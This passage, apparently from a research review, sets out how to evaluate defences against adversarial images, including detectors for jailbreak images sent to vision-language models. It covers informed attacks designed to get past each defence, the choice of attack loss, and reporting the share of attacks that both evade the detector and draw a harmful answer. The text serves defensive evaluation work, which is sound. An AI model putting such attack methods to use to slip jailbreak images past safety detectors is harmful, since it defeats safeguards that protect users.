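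The detector keeps some value against an informed attacker, but perhaps not much. If the scores for clean and attacked images followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.793 would mean catching about 12% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't say what their informed attacker optimised, or whether a longer search would have done better. As with the dropout detector, a poor choice of loss for the attack can make a weak detector look strong.

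### What a convincing evaluation reports

Testing should start only after the designers have fixed every detail of the defence. Athalye and colleagues compare the informed attack to a final exam on unseen data, so if the designers change the defence afterwards, they need a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that people have to design the informed attack by hand for each defence. The automated attack AutoAttack covered four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many detectors.

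The attacker's loss should measure what the attacker needs, so that a better value always means a stronger attack. The evaluation should also show that a longer search and a larger budget don't change the result suspiciously, as Lin and colleagues did for their purifiers.

When a defence is tested against several attacks, an image should count as a success only if the defence withstands all of them. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another on the other half, each leaves a robust accuracy of 50% when reported separately, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image always succeeds.

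Carlini and Wagner ask for the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, or preferably a full ROC curve. AUROC alone isn't enough, and it can't be used for Tramèr's comparison with known classifiers. That comparison requires the share of images that the system labels correctly when clean and either rejects or labels correctly under every attack. For jailbreak images, the equivalent is the share of attacks that both pass the detector and get a harmful answer, reported alongside the share that succeed with a blank picture.

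The clean images should resemble what the system will receive in use, which the pairs used to set CIDER's threshold did not. The evaluation should also include a filter that needs little computation, such as JPEG compression, set to reduce performance on clean images by the same amount as the defence. If the defence is random, its designers should fix in advance how many runs they will combine and how, then score every attack with fresh random numbers.

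Sample sizes need to count distinct attacked images, not pairs of images and questions.

Other researchers also need the code. Carlini and Wagner couldn't get it for seven of the ten detectors they studied, even after asking, and had to rebuild those detectors themselves. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences they studied, but the code for MirrorCheck (2024) was not public.
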